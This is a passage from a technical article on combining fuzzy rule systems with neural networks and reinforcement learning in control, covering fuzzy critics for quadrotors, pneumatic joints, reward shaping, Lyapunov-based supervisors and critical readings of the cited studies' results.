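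More words per input are useful where the plant needs special treatment. In another example from Kober and Babuška, static friction holds an electric motor in place when the voltage is low, so a proportional controller leaves a small error. They added words for "positive small" and "negative small" errors, and two rules that keep the voltage large enough to overcome the friction. But adding evenly spaced words everywhere can make a fuzzy controller more like a linear one. Passino and Yurkovich point out that with more such words, the controller's response approaches a flat plane over a larger region, and a much simpler controller could produce that plane.

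### Checking a finished table

**Completeness.** *Complete Rule Bases*, a guide from the control software maker NI, defines a rule base as complete if at least one rule is active for every combination of input words. If some combinations have no rule, the engineer must specify a default output, because the weighted mean would otherwise be zero divided by zero.

An incomplete table can be a sensible design. A lecture from OVGU, the university in Magdeburg, describes a controller that balances a pole on a cart with 19 rules, although seven words for each of its two inputs would allow 49. Watts, in *Intelligent Information Systems*, suggests asking whether "no response" is acceptable in the situations the rules leave out. For a supervisor it often isn't, because the empty cells tend to be the unusual states in which the learned controller most needs correcting.

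Writing the rules as a grid instead of a long list prevents two rules from having the same conditions but different outputs, because each cell holds only one entry. The engineer should also compare the table with the code that replaces it. Entering the nine corner, edge and centre values into the quadcopter's formula takes a few minutes and reveals the reversed sign.

Two patterns help to find misplaced entries. In a table like the quadcopter's, the correction should never decrease as e or ė increases. Reversing the signs of both inputs should also reverse the sign of the correction, if the plant behaves the same way in both directions. Height only partly meets this condition because the rotors cannot pull the drone down faster than gravity, and a parcel reduces the thrust available for climbing. An expert may therefore have good reasons to use different corrections for "too low" and "too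 high".

A reliable way to check the sign of the corrections is to give each axis a small positive command and observe which way the plant moves. The engineer can then place the plant on each side of its target and confirm that the correction reduces the error. For a drone, the test should include several headings, and for other plants it should cover every condition in which the response might reverse. Learning is best switched off during the test, since the earlier calculation shows how quickly a network can go wrong if it trains on reversed corrections.

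**Behaviour in the loop.** A table that passes all these checks can still make the plant unstable, because stability also depends on delays and on how strongly the plant responds. Kober and Babuška list tests of stability and performance separately from completeness, and concede that fuzzy supervisors are ad hoc and difficult to analyse. Jantzen suggests first filling the table with values that make it equivalent to a tuned PID controller, then checking that the response is exactly the same. Any difference points to a mistake in the scaling or the code. The engineer puts in the intended rules only after this check.

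**Behaviour at the limits.** Fuzzy rules respond differently to small and large errors, so a test with only small errors can miss serious faults. Passino and Yurkovich tuned their simulated pendulum controller until it balanced quickly from a small tilt. They then hit the cart with a force of 600 newtons for a fiftieth of a second, and the pendulum fell. The controller's strongest rules gave a force of 100 newtons. When Passino and Yurkovich doubled this to 200 and left the weaker rules at 50, the pendulum recovered from the same blow and still balanced almost exactly as before from a small tilt.

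## A pneumatic joint whose fuzzy controller stays active while the network learns

Sarabakha and Kayacan had to pre-train their networks because the networks alone generated the drone's commands, and an untrained network would probably have crashed it. In 2023, Chen and colleagues described a controller for a flexible, air-driven joint. Its deep fuzzy network needs no pre-training and learns while the joint moves. Two fuzzy rule systems run alongside the network. One contributes to the control signal throughout, and the other supplies the network's training signal.

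Such joints are hard to control precisely. Air is compressible, so pressure builds up with a delay after a valve opens, and flexible parts stretch and rub in ways that are difficult to model. A year earlier, in *Data-driven Takagi–Sugeno fuzzy system modeling and predictive control*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) had trained a fuzzy model of the joint offline on data, merged its similar rules, and used it in a predictive controller with a single-layer neural network. Both the model and the network could keep learning online. On a real joint, the maximum tracking error was below 3°, compared with more than 5° for a traditional fuzzy controller.

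Those figures come from the older design and don't measure the accuracy of the 2023 one. They do suggest that fuzzy rules alone can move such a joint tolerably well, and a controller without pre-training has to rely on those rules at first.

### How the fuzzy system hands over to the network

The standard way to run two controllers in parallel is to add their outputs:

u = u_f + u_n

Here the fuzzy system produces u_f and the network produces u_n. Suppose a joint needs 100 kPa to hold its target angle, and the fuzzy rules give 20 kPa for each degree of error. The joint comes to rest where the two outputs add up to 100 kPa.

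| Network's output | Fuzzy system's output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kPa | 100 kPa | 5° |
| 60 kPa | 40 kPa | 2° |
| 100 kPa | 0 kPa | 0° |

If the untrained network's output is close to zero, the joint performs no worse than it would with the fuzzy rules alone. The joint can therefore start work at once, and its movements provide the training data. Random starting weights don't ensure that the first outputs are small, but a designer can set the last layer's weights to zero.

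This arrangement is much older than deep fuzzy networks. In feedback-error-learning, the output of a single ordinary feedback controller goes to the plant and also serves as the error that trains the network. *Learning Trajectory and Force Control of an Artificial Muscle Arm* (Katayama and Kawato, 1990) uses the scheme in a network model that controls both movement and force. *Learning Control of a Closed Loop System Using Feedback-Error-Learning* (Gomi and Kawato, 1991) keeps the conventional controller in the loop to guarantee that the error goes to zero from any starting state.

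The feedback controller also determines what the network learns. Training stops when the controller's output is zero, which for a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a PID controller without the integral term, means

P·e + D·ė = 0.

The error then decays exponentially with a time constant of D/P, much like the response preferred in the 1979 performance table. Gomi and Kawato (1993), in *Neural Network Control for a Closed-Loop System Using Feedback-Error-Learning*, likewise found that the responses after learning matched those defined by the feedback controller. With separate fuzzy systems for the two jobs, as in the 2023 design, the engineer can set the rules that train the network for a slower response, or for smaller changes, without weakening the rules that act on the joint.

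### Active does not mean influential

In the last row of the table, the fuzzy system is still running but contributes nothing. *Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Control of a Spherical Rolling Robot* (2021) shows the same handover in simulation. A neuro-fuzzy network ran in parallel with a PID controller, and the robot received the PID controller's torque minus the network's. After a finite time, the network took over control of the robot. The two together settled faster than the PID controller alone and handled changes in the robot's parameters better.

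Some designers count on this and spend little effort on the conventional controller. *Control Pneumatic Soft Bending Actuator with Online Learning Pneumatic Physical Reservoir Computing* (2025) adds the output of a PD controller to that of a reservoir computer, a fixed dynamic system in which only the output layer learns. The PD gains need only rough tuning because the PD controller mainly supplies suitable data for the learning algorithm. This is a sensible way to get accuracy, but if the network fails later, the actuator will depend on a roughly tuned controller.

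### What a convergence proof can promise

Chen and colleagues analysed the 2023 controller's convergence with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that steadily falls. A much simpler joint is enough to show how such a proof works.

Let the command set the joint's speed, and let w be the amount by which the network's output is too high, in degrees per second. A fixed controller adds k·e, and the network learns in proportion to the error at a rate η:

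ė = −k·e − w

ẇ = η·e

For the Lyapunov function, take

V = ½e² + w²/(2η).

Its rate of change is e·ė + w·ẇ/η. After substitution, the two terms that contain e·w cancel, which leaves

V̇ = −k·e².

If k is positive, V falls whenever there is an error, and the error goes to zero. If k is zero, V never falls, and the joint swings back and forth indefinitely. In this example, all the damping comes from the controller that stays active. (A training signal that includes ė can supply damping too.)

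The result depends on several assumptions:

- Some setting of the network's weights gives exactly the right output.
- The right output stays constant, or at least changes slowly compared with the learning.
- The joint responds at once, and in the expected direction.
- The valves can deliver whatever the controller commands.

Proofs for real networks usually relax the first assumption and show only that the error ends up within some band around zero. The second assumption fails while the plant is drifting, but the proof applies again once the plant settles into its new behaviour. The third is hard to satisfy in a pneumatic joint because air pressure lags behind the valve.

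Convergence is also a weak guide to how large the error gets along the way. Suppose k is 2 per second, η is 1 per second squared, and the network's output starts 10°/s too high with the joint on target. The error peaks at 3.7° after one second and falls to 0.3° after five, but the Lyapunov function guarantees only that it never exceeds 10°. For a joint beside somebody's arm, that limit may matter more than eventual accuracy, and a designer who needs a tighter limit has to use a supervisor that keeps the state within set bounds.

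### A fuzzy critic for a quadrotor

A fuzzy critic, like the rules in the 2019 quadcopter, trains a network without adding anything to the control signal. Pourmoayed, Ranjbar and Heidarpour (2025) tested one on a simulated 40-gram quadrotor in *Improving quadrotor trajectory tracking by replacing PD critics with fuzzy critics*. The critic in this kind of controller evaluates the current tracking and produces a training signal r. This signal is usually a weighted sum of the tracking error and its rate of change, r = k₁·e + k₂·ė. They replaced the sum with nine Mamdani rules that take the same two inputs.

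The drone has six neuro-fuzzy networks, one for each position coordinate and each angle. Each rule in a network has an output of the form a·e + b·ė + c. The membership functions stay fixed, and learning changes only a, b and c:

- a increases by η·r·e·s
- b increases by η·r·ė·s
- c increases by η·r·s

Here, s is the rule's share of the total activation. Suppose a single rule is active, the error is steady at 0.5 m, r is 0.1 and η is 0.1. Then c rises by 0.01 and a by 0.005, so the network's output for the same state rises by 0.0125. For the y-axis, the changes have a minus sign, which resolves the sign problem left by the quadcopter's printed formula.

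The critic's rules match the quadcopter's table in all but two cells. In those two, a drone that is on target but moving gets a small correction instead of a big one, so position and movement count equally. If the fuzzy terms are evenly spaced, the table is close to one that adds its two inputs, and under Jantzen's conditions it would be exactly a PD critic. The fuzzy critic therefore differs from a PD critic mostly in the curved shape of its membership functions, the levelling-off at large errors and the overall size of its output.

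### How much the fuzzy critic gained

The simulated drone followed a spiral with a radius of 10 m, flying at 5 m/s horizontally while climbing at 1 m/s. In a second test, the researchers added a randomly varying torque (white noise) about the drone's x-axis. The table lists root-mean-square errors in centimetres.

| Direction and test | PD critic | Fuzzy critic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, undisturbed | 9.74 | 2.87 | −71% |
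| y, undisturbed | 15.73 | 9.48 | −40% |
| Height, undisturbed | 0.24 | 0.26 | +11% |
| x, disturbed | 9.80 | 2.74 | −72% |
| y, disturbed | 15.40 | 13.58 | −12% |
| Height, disturbed | 0.23 | 0.25 | +8% |

The abstract claims an improvement of "more than 39%", which fits the two horizontal directions in the undisturbed test. The height error grew by a fraction of a millimetre. The combined error in all three directions fell by about 46% without the disturbance and 24% with it.

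The y-axis figures hardly support the abstract's further claim that the fuzzy critic has strong disturbance rejection. A moment about the x-axis makes the drone roll, which moves it along y. In that direction the fuzzy critic's error rose by 43%, while the PD critic's fell by 2%. The fuzzy critic still did better, but it lost most of its lead in the one direction the disturbance affected directly.

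It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from fuzzy logic. Pourmoayed and colleagues took the PD gains and the learning rates from an earlier study, but tuned the fuzzy critics by trial and error in their own simulations. The two critics' outputs also differ in size. For a steady x error of 0.5 m, the PD critic gives 0.05, while the fuzzy critic gives more than twice that under the usual Mamdani arithmetic. A larger output r has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so a PD critic with larger gains might have closed part of the gap, but they did not test this.

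White noise is also a mild test of adaptation because, unlike a parcel, it exerts no lasting push on the drone that the network could learn to cancel. The researchers note that they did not test sensor noise, communication delays or actuator limits, and that they compared the fuzzy critic only with the PD critic.

### If the network is badly wrong in the first second

In the quadrotor design, the plant receives only the network's output. If the height network commanded no thrust for the first second, the drone would fall about 4.5 m, using the weight and air drag in the paper's model. The critic would detect the growing error immediately, but it could help only by retraining the network. For x and y, the learning rate during the first ten seconds is also only a tenth of its value after 20 seconds. A low rate protects the network from violent early changes but also slows the correction of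 a bad starting output.

In the pneumatic joint, too, the network's first bad command reaches the valves uncorrected, because the fuzzy system acts on the tracking error and there is none at the first instant. The difference appears as soon as the joint begins to move, because the fuzzy system then counteracts the error before the network has learned to.

The simple joint from the convergence example gives an idea of how much this helps. The network again starts 10°/s too high, but the training signal is now e + ė, which is closer to what the fuzzy critic computes. These are the errors after one second:

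| | No second controller | Fixed controller active |
|---|---|---|
| Network frozen | 10.0° | 4.3° |
| Network learning | 5.3° | 2.7° |

The fixed controller roughly halves the error whether or not the network learns. Without learning, though, the joint would settle 5° from its target.

This protection fails if the network's error is larger than the fuzzy system can offset. Suppose the joint needs 100 kPa and the fuzzy rules can add or subtract at most 150 kPa. If the network's output is −40 kPa, the fuzzy system can still supply the missing 140 kPa, and the joint holds 7° from its target. At −60 kPa it would need to supply 160 kPa, and the joint keeps moving away. The engineer can prevent this by limiting the network's output to a range inside −50 to 250 kPa. That takes one line of code, but the limits depend on the load, so they must allow for the heaviest load the joint may carry.

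## Fuzzy rules combined with reinforcement learning

When fuzzy rules train a network, as in the quadcopter and the pneumatic joint, they have to supply a direction, such as more or less thrust. Reinforcement learning needs only a numerical score, called the reward, after each action a policy tries, and it changes the policy to increase the total reward. Many methods also estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward expected from there on under the policy, with later rewards counting for less.

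Designers have added fuzzy logic at several points in this process, and where they add it determines whether it can still do anything once the policy is in use.

| Position of the fuzzy part | What it does | Active after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Scores the policy's behaviour | No |
| Estimate of long-run value | Makes the estimate more cautious | No |
| State description | Converts measurements into degrees of membership | Yes, if the network needs them as inputs |
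| Control loop | Sets gains or changes actions | Yes |

*Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) divides fuzzy reinforcement learning methods into two groups by learning algorithm. One group learns the value of each action, and the other adjusts the policy directly. Glorennec's fuzzy Q-learning belongs to the first group, and its rules have fuzzy conditions but output ordinary numbers.

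### In the reward: drone racing

A racing drone should fly fast between gates and slow down to get through them. Şahin, Dang and colleagues (2026) expressed this as fuzzy rules for a simulated drone in *Fuzzy Logic Theory-based Adaptive Reward Shaping for Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARS)*. The rules use the drone's speed and its distance from the next gate to compute one part of the reward, which is high when the drone flies fast far from the gate or slowly close to it. Other parts reward passing a gate and hovering at the finish, and penalise collisions.

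The comparison method replaces the fuzzy reward with potential-based shaping, which rewards the drone for getting closer to the gate and penalizes it for moving away. These rewards and penalties largely cancel if the drone returns to where it started, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The fuzzy reward doesn't guarantee this. The drone receives it at every step, even while hovering just in front of a gate, so the reward for passing the gate has to be large enough to make passing better than hovering.

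The researchers trained the policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. They used five random seeds for each reward. On the easy course, with six gates 60 cm wide, the drone passed the last gate in over 95% of runs on average with every reward. On the medium course, with eight gates at varying heights, every reward gave over 90%, with the non-fuzzy one slightly higher than the others.

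The gates on the hard course were 45 cm wide, leaving about 6 cm on either side of the drone, and were rotated by up to 60°. On this course, the policies trained with Mamdani rules averaged more than 90% and varied least between seeds. Their gate-passing performance settled after about 100 rounds of training, compared with 150 for the non-fuzzy reward. Some non-fuzzy runs reached 95%, but the results varied widely. Şahin and colleagues report a gain in success rate of up to about 5%, so the main benefit is more reliable training on a difficult task.

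After training, the reward is no longer needed and the drone flies with a frozen network, so no fuzzy rule would respond if the drone picked up a parcel.

### In the estimate of long-run value: Fuz-RL

Safe reinforcement learning tracks a cost alongside the reward, for instance one point whenever a drone leaves its permitted range of heights. The policy is trained to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost within a limit. A policy that stays within the limit in training may exceed it when the plant changes. In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by making the value estimates more cautious.

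Training normally estimates the value V of a state s with the Bellman equation:

V(s) = average of (r + γ·V(s′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The fuzzy Bellman operator combines the next-state values for several levels of disturbance with a Choquet integral, a kind of average in which the weights of single outcomes need not add up to 1.

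Suppose the next state is worth 10 under a small disturbance and 4 under a large one. Each outcome alone has a weight of 0.3, and the two together have a weight of 1. The Choquet integral starts with the lower value at full weight, then adds the step up to the higher value, multiplied by that outcome's own weight:

4 × 1 + (10 − 4) × 0.3 = 5.8

The ordinary mean is 7. The integral's result, 5.8, is also the lowest possible mean if each outcome has a probability of at least 0.3, because the worst case then gives the value 4 a probability of 0.7. With single weights of 0.5, the integral equals the ordinary mean, and with single weights of 0, it equals the worst outcome, 4. For costs, where high values are bad, a mirrored version gives the highest possible mean instead.

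Wan and colleagues prove that repeated use of the operator converges to a single solution, as with the ordinary Bellman equation. Their equivalence theorem then states that training with Choquet integrals solves the same problem as planning for the worst plant model in a given set. It requires three conditions:

- Every probability distribution that the weights allow belongs to the set.
- The model with the lowest reward is among those the weights allow.
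- So is the model with the highest cost.

These conditions largely determine the estimate. If the set includes a plant on which the large disturbance always occurs, the second condition forces the weight of the better outcome in the example to 0, and the estimate becomes 4. The method is then exactly as cautious as worst-case planning, which the researchers criticise as too conservative. In one simulation, they report 2.17 times the return of a worst-case method. If both methods used the same set of models, this difference is hard to reconcile with the two being equivalent, so the learned weights probably did not meet the conditions.

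In the printed implementation, a neural network chooses the weights, and its final step makes them add up to 1, which reduces the Choquet integral to an ordinary weighted mean. The appendix names a different final step that avoids this. The printed formula for rewards also sorts the values in the wrong order for a cautious estimate, and would give 8.2 in the example above.

The experiments are more encouraging. Wan and colleagues added their method to three safe-learning algorithms: PPOL, which is PPO with an adjustable penalty for cost; CUP, which makes conservative updates; and CPPO, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The table shows the results for a simulated quadrotor that followed a path while its mass and inertia varied.

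| Algorithm | Return, original | Return, with Fuz-RL | Violations, original | Violations, with Fuz-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOL | 203 | 194 | 58% | 38% |
| CUP | 152 | 168 | 12% | 12% |
| CPPO | 124 | 151 | 73% | 59% |

The main experiments consisted of 36 such comparisons on cart-pole and quadrotor tasks with disturbed measurements, actions or dynamics. Fuz-RL lowered the share of violations in 29, left it unchanged in five and raised it in two. It improved the return in 31. Compared with RAMU, a method designed for uncertain models, Fuz-RL had higher returns in 83% of cases but fewer violations in only 53%. The improved policies can still be far from safe, as in the table's 38% and 59% cases.

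Fuz-RL also contains no if-then rules, despite its name. An engineer cannot read its weights as expert advice. The weights are used only during training, and the finished policy runs without them.

### In the state description: a cart-pole controller

Mohammadian KhalafAnsar, Rohten and Keighobadi (2025), in *A Hybrid Type-2 Fuzzy Double DQN with Adaptive Reward Shaping*, used a controller with interval type-2 fuzzy sets to describe the angle and angular velocity of a pole balanced on a moving cart. To allow for uncertain measurements, these sets give the degree of membership as a range, say from 0.5 to 0.7, instead of a single value such as 0.6.

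A double deep Q-network learns which action to take. One network estimates the value of each possible action, and a second evaluates the one chosen, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The shaped reward favours a steady angle and long survival.

The controller succeeded in every attempt by episode 20, while a standard deep Q-network and other baselines needed more than 100 episodes to become reliable. Its final performance was about 15–20% better than that of two advanced variants, C51 and prioritised replay. PPO did badly, although it usually learns to balance a cart-pole easily, so the baselines may have been poorly tuned. The design combines fuzzy sets, a modified network and a shaped reward, and the main results don't separate their effects.

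The paper's abstract does not specify whether the fuzzy layer stays active after training. If the network takes membership degrees as inputs, the layer has to keep running, but it only encodes the state for the network and does not check the resulting action.

### In the control loop: a learned agent adjusts the fuzzy rules

In the preprint *Hybrid 49-Rule Fuzzy Supervisory PID with Online Soft Actor-Critic Meta-Tuning* (2025), independent researcher Davoud Soltani Sehat describes a robot-arm controller in which fuzzy rules remain active. The learned part supervises the fuzzy part, reversing the usual roles.

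Each joint has a PID controller that runs 1,000 times a second. A table of 49 rules for the error and its rate of change adjusts the three PID gains. A small neural network, trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm, acts only ten times a second. It reads summaries of recent performance, such as the error over the last second, and may change only three scaling factors, each between 0.5 and 2.5. For the proportional gain, the result is

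K = K₀·(1 + α·ΔK),

where K₀ is the normal gain, ΔK the change from the table and α the learned factor. If the table asks for a 20% increase, the actual increase lies between 10% and 50%. The network can strengthen or weaken the table's correction but cannot reverse it.

Limits on α alone don't make the gain safe. If the table specified a 50% reduction and α were 2.5, the gain would become −0.25·K₀, and the controller would push the joint away from its target. The table's reductions must stay below 40% to prevent this, but the preprint does not state such a limit. Another fuzzy supervisor raises all gains by up to 50% when the error exceeds 0.3 radians and reduces them when the joint is close to its target and nearly still.

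The reported root-mean-square errors, in radians, are roughly half those of the same controller with fixed factors:

| Test | Fixed factors | Learned factors |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, wave-like path | 0.184 | 0.098 |
| Payload jumps to 2.5 kg | 0.233 | 0.112 |
| Constant disturbing torque | 0.271 | 0.133 |
| Fast movement between points | 0.201 | 0.106 |

Energy use fell by 28–29%. The error on the wave-like path was 0.138 when the network stopped learning after pre-training and 0.119 without the extra fuzzy supervisor. A policy that controlled the arm alone had a lower error, 0.087, but took more than 15 milliseconds per decision, too long for a loop that repeats every millisecond.

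These figures need independent confirmation. The preprint says the controller ran on a real Siemens industrial computer connected to a simulated arm, but its appendix attributes the results to analytical modelling and numerical simulation. It explains how the computer runs the trained network but not how the computer continues training it. Its comparison of methods is supposed to average all four tests, but the values for the two fuzzy controllers are identical to those for the wave-like path. The code link is a placeholder. *Hybrid 49-Rule Fuzzy Supervisory PID with Online Soft Actor-Critic Meta-Tuning* (Soltani Sehat and Soltani Sehat, 2026), a later version with a student as second author, repeats the results and lists keywords about green hydrogen. The design is still a useful example of how to limit a learned component's influence, but the preprint is weak evidence that it works.

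### Fuzzy rules that change a trained policy's action

The drone with the parcel needs the opposite arrangement, in which fuzzy rules correct a trained policy's actions based on the tracking error. Well-documented tests of this on real machines are hard to find, though some may exist. The best-documented related case uses fuzzy weights to blend the actions of several trained policies, but the weights depend on the plant's physical properties instead of the tracking error.

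Haddad, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzzy Ensembles of Reinforcement Learning Policies for Robotic Systems with Varied Parameters*, flew a 1,264-gram quadrotor with a 62-gram load on a cable. They had trained one policy for a cable of 0.5 m and another for 1 m. The action sent to the drone is

u = μ₁·π₁ + μ₂·π₂,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two policies' actions. The weights μ₁ and μ₂ add up to 1 and depend on how close the actual cable length is to each training length. With a common setting of the formula, a 0.6 m cable would give weights of 0.94 and 0.06. Because a mixture of conflicting actions can be worse than either one, the method also discards policies whose actions differ too much from the others'.

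In the test, the cable was 0.75 m long. The drone used each policy for 15 seconds and then the blend.

| Controller | Root-mean-square position error |
|---|---|
| Policy for 0.5 m | 4.90 cm |
| Policy for 1 m | 4.45 cm |
| Blend | 3.43 cm |
| Blend, with added wind | 5.24 cm |

The blend's error was 23% lower than the better policy's, but only 7% lower in one horizontal direction. The cable length of 0.75 m is exactly halfway between the two training lengths, so the formula gives each policy a weight of one half. The flight therefore shows that averaging the actions helped, but not whether fuzzy weights are better than a plain average. The cable length also stayed the same, so the flight did not test how the weights respond to drift.

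Haddad and colleagues simulated drift with a pendulum whose length and mass jumped during the swing. An estimator inferred the new values from the motion, and the blend brought the pendulum upright. A single policy trained on random lengths and masses failed, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because the mass rose to 3 kg and that policy had trained only on masses up to 2.5 kg. The method also depends on estimating the right parameters. For example, a damaged propeller could cause a large tracking error without changing the cable length, so the weights would not change.

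Alkhodre, Abi Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fuzzy–PPO Control for Precision UAV Spraying*, come closer to an error-correcting supervisor, but only in simulation. According to their equations, a PPO policy sets the thrust of each rotor on a crop-spraying drone, and a table of nine fuzzy rules adds the same correction to all four:

thrust = policy's thrust + fuzzy correction

The rules use the height error and the vertical speed. When the drone moved to a hover at 5 m, it overshot by 2.2% with the combined controller, 7.8% with PPO alone and 14.0% with a PID controller. The remaining height errors were 8, 15 and 20 cm, respectively.

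Other passages describe the system differently. In one, the policy chooses target heights and angles, and the fuzzy controllers fly the drone towards them. In another, the policy's output multiplies the fuzzy command. The difference matters because the rules do the basic flying in both of these versions, whereas in the first version they correct a policy that controls the motors.

The equations also use the drone's current total mass to convert the policy's output into thrust, so thrust increases with the load before any fuzzy rule applies. A real drone would need a load sensor to do this. Alkhodre and colleagues also trained one policy with the fuzzy layer and another without it, so their comparison does not show the effect of adding the rules to an already trained policy.

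## Supervisors derived from a stability proof

An expert who writes "big increase" in a rule table gives the direction of a correction, but its size is a matter of judgement. A designer can instead use known limits on the plant to calculate how large the correction must be in the worst case. This calculation comes with a proof that the plant stays within a set range. The proof holds only if the limits are correct, and drift can change them.

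### A correction large enough for the worst case

Suppose the state x of a plant should stay between −1 and 1, and changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + u.

The function f describes how the plant moves by itself. Nobody knows it exactly, but the engineer knows that its size never exceeds 2. A neural network supplies the command u_N. When |x| reaches 1, the supervisor adds

u_s = −sgn(x)·(|u_N| + 2 + η),

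where sgn(x) is 1 for a positive x and −1 for a negative one. The first term in brackets cancels the worst the network could be doing, the second cancels the worst the plant could be doing, and η is a small margin.

The proof uses the Lyapunov function V = ½x², the same kind of energy-like quantity as in the convergence analysis of the pneumatic joint. Its rate of change is

V̇ = x·(f + u_N) − |x|·(|u_N| + 2 + η) ≤ −η·|x|.

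While the supervisor is active, |x| therefore shrinks by at least η per second. The proof uses only the network's current output, which the supervisor can read, so it holds regardless of how well the network has learned.

Now let drift raise the limit on |f| from 2 to 3, with η = 0.5. If the plant pushes outwards at 3 and the network at 4, the result is

ẋ = 3 + 4 − (4 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.5,

and x leaves its range at 0.5 per second with the supervisor at full strength. It won't always escape, because the plant or the network may happen to push inwards, but the guarantee is gone. A margin of 1.5 would have covered this change. The engineer would have had to foresee it, though, and accept a stronger correction every time the supervisor acted.

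The correction is stronger than it needs to be. If the network is pushing inwards at 4, the supervisor still adds 6.5 in the same direction, for a total of 10.5. Subtracting u_N itself instead of its absolute value would give a total of only 2.5 with the same guarantee, and would in effect hand control to a trusted controller.

### Why the control signal chatters

In the worst case without drift, the plant pushes x outwards at 2 per second and the network adds 4 per second, so x approaches its limit at 6 per second. The supervisor switches on at the limit, and x retreats at 0.5 per second. The supervisor switches off as soon as x is back inside the limit.

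At 100 commands a second, x can overshoot the limit by 0.06 before the supervisor responds, and x then takes about 12 samples to return. The command jumps between 4 and −2.5 about eight times a second. Under the proof, x never passes 1, but the proof assumes that the supervisor reacts instantly.

If the designer shrinks the permitted range to zero, the supervisor is always active and becomes a sliding-mode controller, which pushes towards the target with a fixed force on either side. If the correction has a size of 2.5 and nothing else is pushing, each sample moves x by 0.025, so x moves back and forth across zero and the command goes through 50 full cycles a second. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out valves and gears and can shake flexible parts that the model leaves out. Replacing the jump in the correction with a ramp near zero stops the chatter, but a steady disturbance then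 leaves a small error.

### The KAIST controller: one memory for each load

Li-Xin Wang proposed a supervisor of this kind for adaptive fuzzy control in 1993. In *Adaptive Control for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems Based on Multiple Neural Networks*, Lee and Lee (2004) added one to a controller with several networks. They wanted to prevent catastrophic forgetting in machines that alternate between loads.

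Lee and Lee's controller keeps a pair of radial basis function networks for each known task. One network estimates how the plant moves by itself, and the other estimates how strongly it responds to a command. For a new task, the controller blends the stored pairs, giving more weight to those that predict the current motion well. The supervisor stays off until an energy-like measure of the tracking error passes a set level. They prove that all signals then remain bounded under any permissible rule for blending or switching, so an engineer can switch to another permissible rule without redoing the proof.

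The simulated system was a pole on a cart, and the pole's mass varied between 0.1 and 1 kg. The controller faced task 1, task 2, task 1 again and then an unfamiliar task 3. When task 1 returned, the controller with two pairs of networks had only small transient errors, while one with a single pair had to adapt again. For the two known tasks, however, the user specified which pair to use, so this part of the simulation didn't test whether the controller could detect a change of load.

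The comparison also varied the number of networks rather than the supervisor. It shows that memory helps with repeated loads, but doesn't show how often the supervisor had to act or how large its corrections were.

Lee and Lee derived the necessary limits from the cart-pole's equations. An engineer with an unfamiliar machine doesn't have such equations, and the limits change with the load. For a 1 kg cart and a 1 m pole, raising the pole's mass from 0.1 to 1 kg increases its toppling acceleration from the same small tilt by about 49%. A given push on the cart also accelerates the pole 18% less. The supervisor therefore needs about 82% more force to hold the same tilt, so limits derived for the light pole would be far too low.

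### Bounded errors and vanishing errors

Proving that the tracking error stays bounded is a weaker result than proving that it vanishes. In *Adaptive Hybrid Intelligent Control for Uncertain Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2002) designed a similar supervisor for a fuzzy neural controller and simulated it on an inverted pendulum and a chaotic electronic circuit. Their proof that the tracking error vanishes requires the square of the network's approximation error to add up to a finite total over unlimited time. A network that is always slightly wrong does not meet this condition. Lee and Lee concede that the approximation error cannot be zero in a real application, so an engineer can rely on the tracking error staying bounded, but not on it vanishing.

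The supervisor may not be essential even for boundedness. A Chinese paper, *对稳定的模糊自适应控制方案的研究与改进* ("Study and improvement of a stable fuzzy adaptive control scheme"), proves that Li-Xin Wang's 1993 scheme is stable without its supervisory term. A well-chosen learning law can have its own stability proof, but the supervisor can still be worth having because it enforces a limit that the engineer chooses in advance.

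### Wing rock: a supervisor that estimates its own limit

At a high angle of attack, an aircraft with slender triangular wings can start rolling from side to side by itself, a motion called wing rock. *Supervisory Recurrent Fuzzy Neural Network Control of Wing Rock* (Lin and Hsu, 2004) simulated such a wing at a 25° angle of attack. Without control, a small initial roll grew into a lasting oscillation, and a large one made the roll angle diverge.

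Their main controller is a recurrent fuzzy neural network with five rules, and gradient descent adjusts both the rules and their membership functions during operation. It is meant to imitate an ideal controller that would cancel the wing's dynamics exactly. The supervisor compensates for the difference. It is therefore always at work, unlike the one at KAIST, and it acts on

s = ė + k₁·e + k₂·∫e dt,

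which contains the same three terms as a PID controller.

A constant E limits the size of the network's approximation error ε, but nobody knows E in advance. The supervisor uses an estimate Ê instead and pushes s towards zero with that strength. In simplified form, the estimate follows

dÊ/dt = λ·|s|,

where λ is a learning rate. With V = ½s² + (E − Ê)²/(2λ), the terms containing Ê cancel, which leaves

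V̇ ≤ −(E − |ε|)·|s|.

So s and the tracking error both go to zero, even though E is unknown. The proof still assumes that a constant E exists and stays valid while gradient descent changes the network. The rule also has a practical drawback, because |s| is never negative and the estimate can therefore only rise. Sensor noise would slowly increase it during a long flight.

Lin and Hsu compared three controllers. An ordinary sliding-mode controller followed the desired motion but chattered, and a fuzzy version removed the chatter. The new controller greatly reduced the chatter, which Lin and Hsu attribute to the estimated limit. However, it started with empty rules and at first produced large swings in the roll angle and the control signal. After 20 seconds of training, it tracked better than the other two. The convergence proof covers those early swings but does not guarantee that they stay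 within a safe size, and a real aircraft might not survive them.

### When a simulation breaks the theorem's condition

Current designs have kept the sign term. Shen, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-Based Kolmogorov-Arnold Network (KAN) Adaptive Control*, add it to a network whose adjustable parts are curves instead of single weights. The network learns online with no earlier data. They prove that the tracking error goes to zero if the gain of the sign term exceeds the sum of the bounds on the network's approximation error, a remainder from the learning law, and outside disturbances.

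In the simulation, the disturbance alone reached 0.1 but the gain was only 0.01, so the theorem doesn't apply. The controller tracked well anyway, probably because it also contained a proportional term with a gain of 11, which can balance a disturbance of 0.1 with an error of about 0.009. Conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary, so a plant that breaks them may still behave well, and good simulation results don't show that the guarantee applied.

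### Supervisors that need fewer known limits

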